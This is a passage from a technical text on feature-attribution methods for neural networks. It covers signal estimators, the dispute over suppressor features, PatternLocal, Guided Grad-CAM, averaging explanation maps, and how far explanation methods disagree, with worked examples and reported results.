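According to Kindermans and colleagues, this estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear. In the two-feature example, it does so only if the noise averages to zero. In the dataset of four inputs, the noise averages 0.5, and the formula gives a₊ = (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the dataset average from every input before applying the formula restores (1, 0). The criterion doesn't distinguish the two results, because the remainders for (1.5, 0.5) are also uncorrelated with the output. It doesn't penalize the identity estimator either, because that estimator leaves no remainder.

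The criterion can therefore rule out a poor estimate such as the filter, but it doesn't identify the correct one. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that several estimators can satisfy it, and they choose between them partly by experiment.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Once every neuron has a pattern, explaining a prediction takes one backward pass. PatternNet computes the gradient as usual, including the zeros at inactive ReLUs, but replaces each neuron's weights w with its pattern a₊. This gives an estimate of the signal in input space. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the products of weights and patterns, wᵢa₊ᵢ, and returns relevances. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, implements both with nearly the same code, since only the numbers in the backward pass differ. Both methods first need the patterns to be estimated from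 the training data, a step that gradients and LRP don't require.

The network with neurons A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and score A − B shows how the chain works. In the dataset of four inputs, (A, B) is (1, 0) whenever the score is 1 and (0, 1) whenever it is −1. The output's pattern for positive scores is therefore (1, 0), and for A we can use the linear pattern, which is also (1, 0). At the input (3, 2), PatternNet starts with the score of 1, passes 1 to A and 0 to B, then 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. PatternAttribution also multiplies by the weights (1, −1) at both steps and gets the same result, (1, 0).

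If the output neuron uses a linear pattern, the final relevances no longer add up to the score. The pattern averages over positive and negative scores and equals (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying it by the weights gives 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. But B is inactive at (3, 2), so its ReLU blocks its share, and the final relevances are (0.5, 0). Half of the score is lost, even though the output neuron's own explanation satisfied completeness.

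### Experiments on VGG-16

The theory matters for real networks only if their noise has structure. If the noise were independent across features and equally strong in each, the filter would point along the pattern, so the filter-based estimator would be correct and PatternNet could not improve on it.

Kindermans and colleagues measured the quality of the estimators for every neuron of VGG-16. They estimated the patterns on half of the training images, fitted the weights v on the other half, and tested the result on 50,000 separate images. Random directions, used for comparison, removed almost none of the information about the output. The filter-based estimator removed some of it in the first layer but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. In these layers, then, the weights of VGG-16 don't show what its neurons respond to. The linear and two-component estimators did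 much better throughout. They were about equally good in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

A second experiment tested complete relevance maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total relevance. They then replaced up to 100 patches with their average colour, starting at the top of the ranking, and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. From the slowest fall to the fastest, the order was:

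1. random ranking
2. linear estimator
3. filter-based estimator
4. identity estimator
5. two-component estimator, by a large margin

The linear estimator produced the worst maps of the four estimators. This fits the theory poorly, because the linear estimator solves the two-feature example perfectly and beat the filter-based estimator when they were compared neuron by neuron. Good explanations of single neurons evidently don't guarantee a good explanation of the whole network, although the fourth premise requires that they do. The fully connected layers may be responsible, since relevance passes through them first and any error there affects all the layers below.

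The replacement test is also an odd way to judge these methods. Wilming and colleagues analysed a simple version of it in a linear problem with a suppressor and found that removing the suppressor increases the classifier's error unless the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. The test therefore gives higher scores to maps that credit the suppressor, which PatternAttribution is meant not to do. PatternAttribution's clear win shows that it finds patches that influence VGG-16, but it isn't evidence that the method has separated signal from distractor.

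### Patterns as averages

A pattern summarises a dataset rather than the single input being classified. In a linear model, the estimated signal for each input is the same pattern multiplied by that input's score. This is correct in the two-feature example, where the class information takes the same form in every input.

A high quality score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a single prediction. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ and the dataset contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each class appears in two forms, just as a bird might be recognisable by its comb in one photograph and by its tail in another. The pattern is (0.5, 0.5), and the remainders are uncorrelated with the output, so the quality is 1. Yet for the input (1, 0), the linear estimator gives each feature a relevance of 0.5, even though x₂ is zero. The two-component estimator gives the same answer. Input times gradient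 gives (1, 0), which explains this prediction better.

This problem affects deep networks less because different inputs activate different neurons. If one neuron detects combs and another detects tails, the backward pass uses only the patterns of the neurons that were active. But each pattern is still an average over all the inputs that activate its neuron.

The explanation also depends on the dataset. If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated and varied equally, the pattern for the model x₁ − x₂ would be (0.5, −0.5), and an input with a score of 1 would get relevances of (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), even though the weights, the input and the score could all be the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a reason to use the data. The same weights may cancel noise when features are correlated and add up separate pieces of evidence when they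 are independent, and the weights alone don't show which. This is a good argument for using the data to find out what role a feature plays, but it is less convincing for explaining how the model computed a particular score, since the calculation is identical in both cases.

### The dispute over suppressors

The most contested part of this account is whether x₂ should have zero relevance. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) treat credit to a suppressor as a false positive. Haufe and colleagues defend this view with the statistical association property, which requires an attribution method to give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the class.

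Their argument starts from how people use explanations. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. A regulator who sees sex highlighted in a map can't tell which, and may object to the second kind of model even though it does what the regulator wants.

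In an example from *cc-Shapley*, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Without the noise, a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and a diabetic who ate nothing both have a value of 125. A good model must therefore lower its risk estimate when breakfast was large, so ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative relevance. A reader could take this to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

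The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should report what the model does. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes attributions for a loan decision as showing how much each feature influenced the decision for a specific applicant. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this use of attributions in general, but do not discuss suppressors by name. For this purpose, they recommend Shapley values that replace absent features independently of the present ones. This version gave the suppressor x₂ a value of −1.5 at (3, 2).

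Chen and colleagues tested this version on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further than with Shapley values that take correlations into account. For an applicant who wants a different decision, the first ranking is clearly more useful, because changing a feature that the model ignores achieves nothing. But the experiment measured only the model's prediction. As Haufe and colleagues point out, changing a suppressor may alter the predicted risk without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

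Chen and colleagues recommend Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data when the aim is to learn about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. These Shapley values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to related genes that the model had left out. Spreading credit this way is a fault when the question is about the model. In another experiment, a mortality model had no access to body mass index, but these Shapley values still gave the index some importance because it correlated with features the model did use.

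Much of the disagreement comes from the word "use". Haufe and colleagues doubt that a model uses a suppressor if its output is statistically independent of that feature, as the output of x₁ − x₂ is independent of x₂. When the noise that both features measure rises, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the score stays the same. But if someone edits only x₂ in the model's input, the score changes by the full amount of the edit. Whether the model uses x₂ therefore depends on which kind of change is meant.

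Whether a feature counts as a false positive can depend on the purpose of the explanation. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to remove features that the model doesn't use. A developer who relied on the pattern would delete x₂ and make the classifier less accurate. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. Their remaining criticism is that users routinely read attribution maps as evidence about the class. The label "false positive" is fair for maps read that way, but not for maps presented and read as descriptions of the model.

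The statistical association property has weaknesses of its own. It only separates features with no association from all others. Wilming and colleagues note that if a suppressor also carries a small part of the signal, it is unclear how much importance it should get. The property also fails for features that are informative only in combination, as *cc-Shapley* argues. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 at random, and let the class be their product. Neither feature alone says anything about the class, so the pattern is (0, 0), although together they determine it completely. (The paper's own example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature alone is in fact informative.)

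*cc-Shapley* tries to keep such combinations while excluding suppressors. It measures the importance of one feature while setting the others to fixed values by intervention, rather than just observing them. Setting a patient's glucose this way breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer gives any information about diabetes and gets an importance of zero. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. This may be realistic for a blood test, but nobody has a causal diagram for the pixels of a photograph.

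### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, keeps the pattern formula but gives up the chain of neurons. They report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on nonlinear problems with suppressors. PatternLocal instead treats the classifier as a single function and approximates it near the input to be explained:

1. It describes the input with fewer numbers if necessary, such as one for each superpixel, a small region of similar pixels. The function h(x) stands for this description.
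2. It fits a linear model with weights w around the input. One way to do this is LIME, which switches random regions of the image off, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a regression to the results.
3. It applies the linear model to the training data, which gives an output ỹ = w · h(x) for each example.
4. It looks for the pattern that best predicts the features from ỹ, giving more weight to training examples close to the input.

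The last step is a weighted regression:

a = argmin over u of E[Π(h(x)) ‖h(x) − uỹ‖²] + λ‖u‖²

The kernel Π gives the weight of each training example, and λ penalises large values to keep the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby. For features that average to zero, the solution is

a = cov_Π(h(x), ỹ) / (var_Π(ỹ) + λ),

which is the earlier pattern formula with a weighted covariance and variance. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ rather than the true label because a regression on the label would explain the task and not the classifier.

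An XOR problem, in which the class depends on a combination of features, illustrates PatternLocal. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), and x₃ appears to matter as much as x₁. PatternLocal gives a result proportional to (1, 2, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 inputs, PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no credit on average, while LIME and the gradient gave it substantial credit.

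The derivation of the exact zero has a gap, because it uses the covariances of the whole dataset in a formula that is supposed to weight nearby examples. Those covariances are correct only for a very wide kernel. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a variance of 1 and the kernel is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the result is proportional to (7, 11, 2), so the suppressor keeps some credit. With an extremely narrow kernel, the weighted data spread equally in all directions, so the features look uncorrelated and the method returns the gradient (1, 2, 1). Removing the suppressor therefore requires a kernel so wide that it averages over much of the dataset instead of concentrating on the input.

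Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which Tetris shapes determine the class. The background is noise, and in half of the test conditions the noise is smooth, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors. They measured how far each map's relevance lay from the true shape and how much fell outside it. PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did so when the shapes could appear anywhere in any orientation, provided the noise wasn't smooth.

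With freely placed shapes and smooth noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge detectors, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat it. These filters mark sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier, and they do well here because sharp outlines stand out against smooth noise. A map can therefore score well on this test without explaining the classifier.

The comparison also gave PatternLocal an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on separate images by comparing its maps with the known correct answer. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, including the kernel width, while the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had none. A user with real images has no correct answer to tune against, and the kernel width determines how much credit a suppressor still gets.

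Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the distance between a map's relevance and the true lesions, scaled by the largest possible distance, and the share of relevance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only relevances above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside, above 0.9 |
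|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

With all relevances included, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients and both edge detectors. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the restricted comparison more realistic, because people look mainly at the brightest regions. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients still placed less relevance outside the lesions on average, with very large differences between scans. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

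PatternLocal also needs training data in which each feature means the same thing in every example. In brain scans taken from a standard angle, a pixel shows roughly the same part of the brain in every patient, so its covariance with the classifier's output is informative. In holiday photographs, the same pixel may show a face, a tree or the sky, and the covariance mixes them. Gjølbye and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for enough training examples near each input, which may be unavailable when data are private or scarce.

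## Combining finished maps by products, averages and joint reading

Researchers can also leave each explanation method unchanged and combine the maps afterwards. This requires no estimate of the signal, but they still have to decide what the combined numbers mean.

### Multiplying a coarse map by a detailed one

Multiplying two maps feature by feature can give a meaningful result. Input times gradient, for example, multiplies an amount by a rate of change to get a share of the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies maps to pick out the right object and also show fine detail. Guided Backpropagation shows the detail, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, multiplied them by a coarse map that does depend on the class.

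The coarse map, Grad-CAM, comes from the last convolutional layer of the network. Each channel of this layer is a grid of activations that records where in the image a certain feature occurs. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the gradient within each channel k, which gives the channel's weight αₖ.
3. Multiply each channel Aᵏ by its weight and add up the channels.
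4. Replace negative sums with zero.

The result is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). For VGG-16 this map has only 14 by 14 positions, so Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it to the image's size before multiplying.

Suppose the layer has two channels and two positions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The first channel's activations are (2, 0) and the second's are (0, 3). For "cat", the channel weights are 1 and −1, so the sum is (2, −3) and the Grad-CAM map is (2, 0). For "dog", the weights are −1 and 1, and the map is (0, 3). If each position covers two pixels, the products could look like this:

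| | Cat's stripe | Cat's plain fur | Dog's ear | Dog's plain fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, either class | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product for "cat" | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM determines which animal appears, and Guided Backpropagation supplies all the contrast between the stripes and the plain fur. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their maps for "tiger cat" highlight the stripes, which they consider important for predicting this kind of cat. But Guided Backpropagation partly copies the image, so the stripes could stand out simply because they have sharp edges. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) cites a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that Guided Grad-CAM still gave convincing pictures when the network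 had random weights, while Grad-CAM alone passed the same test.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the product by showing 43 people maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asking which kind each map depicted. People answered correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than guessing, and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. The study didn't include Grad-CAM alone, so it doesn't show whether the added detail helped.

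In another test, 54 people compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16, they rated its reliability at 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class, so people may have judged the networks partly by how clean the maps looked.

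Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for their product. By this measure, almost all of the product's agreement with occlusion comes from Grad-CAM, the coarser map.

### What averaging guarantees

If several methods estimate the same thing with different errors, their average should be more accurate than a typical one of them. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, prove this under the assumption that a correct map t exists. Let m₁ to m_J be the separate maps and m̄ their mean, and let the error of a map be its squared distance from t. Each map's deviation from t has two parts:

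mⱼ − t = (mⱼ − m̄) + (m̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

‖mⱼ − t‖² = ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² + ‖m̄ − t‖² + 2(mⱼ − m̄) · (m̄ − t).

Now average over all J maps. The last term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

mean error of the maps = error of the mean map + mean squared distance of the maps from m̄.

A squared distance is never negative, so the error of the mean map can't exceed the mean error of the separate maps.

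The averaged map's error can still exceed that of the best individual map. For the linear model x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), take the signal-based relevance (1, 0) as the correct map. The identity estimator gave (3, −2), with an error of 8, and the filter-based estimator gave (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.5. Their mean is (1.75, −0.75), and its error of 1.125 is far below the mean error of 4.25 but more than twice the error of the filter-based map. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would have given exactly (1, 0), but choosing them this way requires knowing the correct map.

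The improvement also depends on how much the maps differ. With baselines of zero and the dataset average, the relevances were (3, −2) and (2.5, −1.5). Both maps assign relevance to the suppressor, and their errors are 8 and 4.5. The mean map's error is 6.125, only slightly below the average of the two errors, 6.25. Averaging cancels errors that point in opposite directions but keeps those the methods share.

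The proof gives no reason to average maps that measure different quantities. Averaging the gradient (1, −1) with the relevance map (3, −2) gives (2, −1.5). If the 2 is a slope, raising x₁ by 0.1 should raise the score by 0.2, but the score rises by only 0.1. If the two numbers are relevances, they should add up to the score of 1, but they add up to 0.5. Each original map is exactly right for the quantity it measures, so there is no single correct map t for the mean to approach. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed".

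Putting the maps on a common scale doesn't solve this. For photographs, Rieger and Hansen keep only the positive values and scale each map so that it sums to 1. At the input (3, 2), this turns both the gradient and the relevance map into (1, 0), and their mean happens to equal the signal. At (0, −1), where the signal is also (1, 0), the scaled maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

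### Averages in practice

Rieger and Hansen averaged maps from different kinds of methods: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They also tried dividing the average at each pixel by the sum of the methods' standard deviation there and a constant, so pixels where the methods disagree count for less. To compare the maps, they divided photographs into about 300 segments, replaced the segments in order of relevance and scored each map by how early the network's output fell, with higher scores being better.

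| Network | Best single method | Mean | Mean adjusted for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain mean beat the best single method on four networks and tied with it on the fifth, which the proof didn't guarantee. The best single method changed from network to network, and with the average, users don't have to guess which it will be. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, however, the mean was no better than Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen suspect that the maps differ less on simple tasks, so averaging helps less.

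Averages are also harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen altered photographs slightly so that the map for one image resembled the map for another, the target. They attacked single methods and the mean of LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient, and the attack on the mean took into account which methods it combined. Over 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the target map by 0.74 to 0.82 for the single methods and by 0.54 for the mean, which is still a large change.

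Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, considered two other properties that a user might want, one of which is simplicity. They measure it by the entropy of the features' shares in a map's total absolute value. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have only one nonzero value, so their entropy is 0, the lowest possible. Their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of log 2, the highest possible for two features. To avoid this, Bhatt and colleagues search for a compromise between the maps that is at least as simple as each of them. For one handwritten 4, their two search procedures lowered the entropy from 3.688 for the simplest single map to 3.575 and 3.208. Any map with only one nonzero pixel would have the minimum entropy, so a low value shows only that a map is easy to read.

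The other property is stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar maps. Bhatt and colleagues replace the Shapley values of an input with a weighted average of those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. In a model that predicts sepsis, this reduced the average distance between the maps of nearby patients from 0.47 to 0.31. But the smoother map may no longer describe the input being explained. In the dataset of four inputs, the nearest neighbour of (3, 2) is (1, 2), which belongs to the other class. With a baseline of zero and only one neighbour, the method would explain a score of 1 with the values (1, −2), which add up to −1. A larger dataset would have closer neighbours, but near the class boundary some of them could still belong to the other class.

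Bhatt and colleagues write that a weighted average is no more unstable than any of its components. Their inequality proves only that it is no more unstable than the components are on average. Measurements by Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, show the difference. They combined up to seven gradient-based methods and computed how much the map changed on average under small changes to the input, where lower is better.

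| Network | Most stable single method | Plain mean | Weights chosen for stability | Weights chosen for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.644 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.792 |
| MLPMixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.696 |

On four of the five networks, the plain mean was less stable than the best single method, which was Guided Backpropagation in three of those cases. Its stability is weak evidence that it explains the prediction well, because a map that barely depends on the network's decision is likely to change little.

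Decker and colleagues replace the equal weights with weights that they choose separately for each prediction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and a solver finds the ones that minimise a chosen measure of quality. This avoids the need for a correct map, because the measure uses only quantities that a computer can calculate. For faithfulness, they use infidelity:

E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

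Here φ is the map and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The formula compares the effect that the map predicts with the actual change in the score. In practice, the solver uses a limited number m of random changes. Decker and colleagues prove that the gap between the resulting weights and the best possible ones shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, so halving the bound on this gap takes four times as many changes.

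The chosen measure also determines what the combined map represents. For the linear model x₁ − x₂, the actual change is always w · I, so infidelity is zero when φ is the gradient (1, −1). Bhatt and colleagues instead set some features to a baseline and compare the change in the score with the sum of those features' attributions. With a baseline of zero, the relevance map (3, −2) fits these changes exactly. If the solver combined these two maps without rescaling them, minimizing infidelity would put all the weight on the gradient, while minimizing a squared-error version of Bhatt and colleagues' measure would put it all on the relevance map.

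*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) extends averaging from several methods to several models. It averages explanations from a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The combined explanation was about as robust as the three models' explanations were on average, and the neural network's own explanations were the most robust. An average over models can show which features matter for a task across several approaches, but it doesn't describe how any one model computed its prediction.

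### Reading where and what together

Instead of merging maps into one, we can keep them apart and connect them through the network's hidden units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes a method of this kind. Concept relevance propagation uses LRP, but restricts the backward pass to a chosen unit:

1. Start with the score of the class and pass it back to the unit's layer.
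2. Set the relevance of every other unit in that layer to zero.
3. Pass the remaining relevance back to the input, which gives a conditional map.
4. Search the dataset for inputs in which the unit has high relevance, and show them as examples of what it detects.

In the earlier network with the score h₁ − h₂, the basic rule at the input (1, 2) gives a conditional map of (1, 2) for h₁ and (1, −2) for h₂. These maps show the opposite effects of x₂, which cancel in the complete map (2, 0). The two conditional maps add up to the complete map, so no information is lost, whereas individual maps can't be recovered from their average.

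For the rooster, such an explanation might show that a third of the score passed through one unit, that the unit's map covers the comb, and that its examples from other photographs all contain jagged red shapes. This is more informative than a bright spot on the comb, but the examples don't reconstruct what the unit responded to in this photograph. Since the examples are all both red and jagged, they also don't show which property mattered. The choice of propagation rule still affects the conditional maps, as it does ordinary relevance maps.

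A large network has too many units to inspect individually, and a unit may have high relevance by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this with a statistical procedure called CUTTIE, which sorts the units of a layer into a tree, with strongly correlated units in the same branch. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether the relevance scores of a branch carry information about the true outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests the smaller branches within a branch only if that branch passes.

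The procedure sets a stricter threshold for smaller groups to limit the probability of even one false finding. With 32 units and an allowed probability of 5%, the p-value must be at most 0.0125 for a group of eight and at most 0.0016 for a single unit.

A simulation with artificial DNA sequences compared the test with picking the units of highest relevance. The network used 16 of its 32 units, but only eight of these detected a short sequence, or motif, that affected the outcome. The other eight were shortcuts. Picking by relevance selected at least one wrong unit in almost all of the 200 repetitions, while the test did so in about 5%. The conditional maps of the shortcuts showed motifs as clean as those of the useful units, so a clear map of what a unit detects is no evidence that the unit is informative about the true outcome.

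The researchers then applied the procedure to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. It selected 112 of 352 units, with a probability of at most 2.5% that any of them was a false finding. The conditional maps of several units matched known binding sites for proteins active in the corresponding cells. The error guarantee covers only the selection of units, and the paper calls the maps descriptive.

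The test doesn't exclude suppressors. If one unit outputs y + e and another outputs only the noise e, the second adds information to the first, so with enough data the test would select it, even though its pattern doesn't indicate the class.

Units also work in groups, which a map for a single unit doesn't show. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use Integrated Gradients to divide the score for each of 50,000 photographs among the channels of a hidden layer. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the results as combinations of a few recurring groups of channels, then trace these groups back to the input.

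The groups were tested by removing channels from ResNet-50 and running it again. Removing the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two groups most closely linked to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Groups based on the channels' contributions also worked better in such tests than groups based on activations alone, probably because a very active channel can lower a score or have no effect on it. The experiment confirms that the channels matter to the class across many photographs, but not that the map for a particular photograph is correct.

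### Training a model so that its explanations agree

All of these methods accept the classifier as it is. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the classifier instead. During training, they penalise it for mistakes and also for disagreement between two of its explanations:

loss = (1 − λ) × classification error + λ × disagreement

The number λ sets the balance between the two goals. The disagreement is high when the gradient and Integrated Gradients correlate poorly, both in their values and in how they rank the features.

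They trained small networks on three datasets with six or seven features each, about bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On the housing data, they measured how often two methods agreed on which of two features was more important. With λ = 0.5, agreement rose from 87% to 96% for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, although training had used neither of the latter two. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points.

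Schwarzschild and colleagues added uninformative random features to test whether the methods agreed only because their maps had become meaningless. LIME ranked at least one of these features among the five most important for 11.8% of the electricity inputs before consensus training and 9.1% afterwards. With SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. The explanations evidently still separated useful features from useless ones. But this is an easy test that doesn't show whether they divided the credit correctly among the useful features.

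Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. This makes sense because in a linear model, the slopes that Integrated Gradients averages all equal the gradient at the input. However, when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with a standard technique that keeps the weights small, agreement hardly improved.

The two-feature example suggests a reason. The model x₁ − x₂ is linear, but at (0, −1) its gradient is (1, −1), while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0, 1). The two maps have a correlation of −1 because one contains slopes and the other contains slopes multiplied by the feature values. Training could make them agree at this input only by changing what the model computes, and the model already classifies every input correctly.

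The main objection to consensus training is that it changes the model that needs explaining. If a bank has already refused a loan, the applicant is owed the original model's reasons, which may differ from those of a retrained model. The objection is weaker before a model goes into use, when a bank choosing between two almost equally accurate models may reasonably prefer the one with simpler behaviour. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe disagreement as something for developers to control, and say that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. They did not test whether people make better judgements about models trained for consensus.

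## How far explanation methods agree, and why they differ

Consensus training makes explanations agree by changing the model. If the model is fixed, we first need to know how much its explanations disagree and whether the disagreement means that one of them is wrong. The answers depend partly on how we define agreement.

### Six measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-four thought that the values from different methods weren't directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model, while Shapley values are shares of the prediction. The data scientists looked instead at the five to ten features with the largest values, and 21 considered two explanations to conflict if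 these top features differed. Many also looked for differences in the features' signs (19) or order (18). Sixteen compared the importance of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only the top k features, those with the largest absolute values. Feature agreement, for instance, is the fraction of the top k features that both maps share. The table applies all six measures, with k = 2, to the maps (2, 0) and (0.67, 1.33), which the basic and positive-only rules of LRP gave for the same two-layer network.

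| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both maps have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists and have the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists and have the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists and have the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
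| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order | 0 |

Feature agreement has its highest value, 1, because with k = 2 both lists contain every feature. With k = 1 it would be 0, since the first map ranks x₁ highest and the second ranks x₂ highest. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here both features move by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/6 = −1, its lowest value.

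The measures also give different values for unrelated maps. If two maps rank n features in random order, their feature agreement averages k/n and their rank agreement averages 1/n. With seven features and k = 5, these averages are 0.71 and 0.14. Krishna and colleagues count values below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so with so few features, the average feature agreement between random maps almost reaches that threshold.

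Rank correlation has the opposite problem with long inputs. Suppose two methods explain a 100-word text and rank the same five words highest, in the same order. If the other 95 words have almost no influence and their order is random, the rank correlation averages only 0.14, even though the two explanations would look identical to anyone who reads just the top five words.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, questioned the use of rank correlation for a different reason. Earlier researchers had judged the attention weights of language models by how well they correlated with the rankings of other attribution methods. Neely and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention weights and several other methods on two types of network, and in most cases none of them agreed. If the other attribution methods don't agree with one another, a low correlation with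 one of them is no evidence that attention weights explain the prediction badly.

### Disagreement in tables, texts and images

Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement between six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. The last of these estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the model's outputs for many combinations of features. They used four datasets:

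- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial risk score rates as likely or unlikely to reoffend
- German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles on four topics
- ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes

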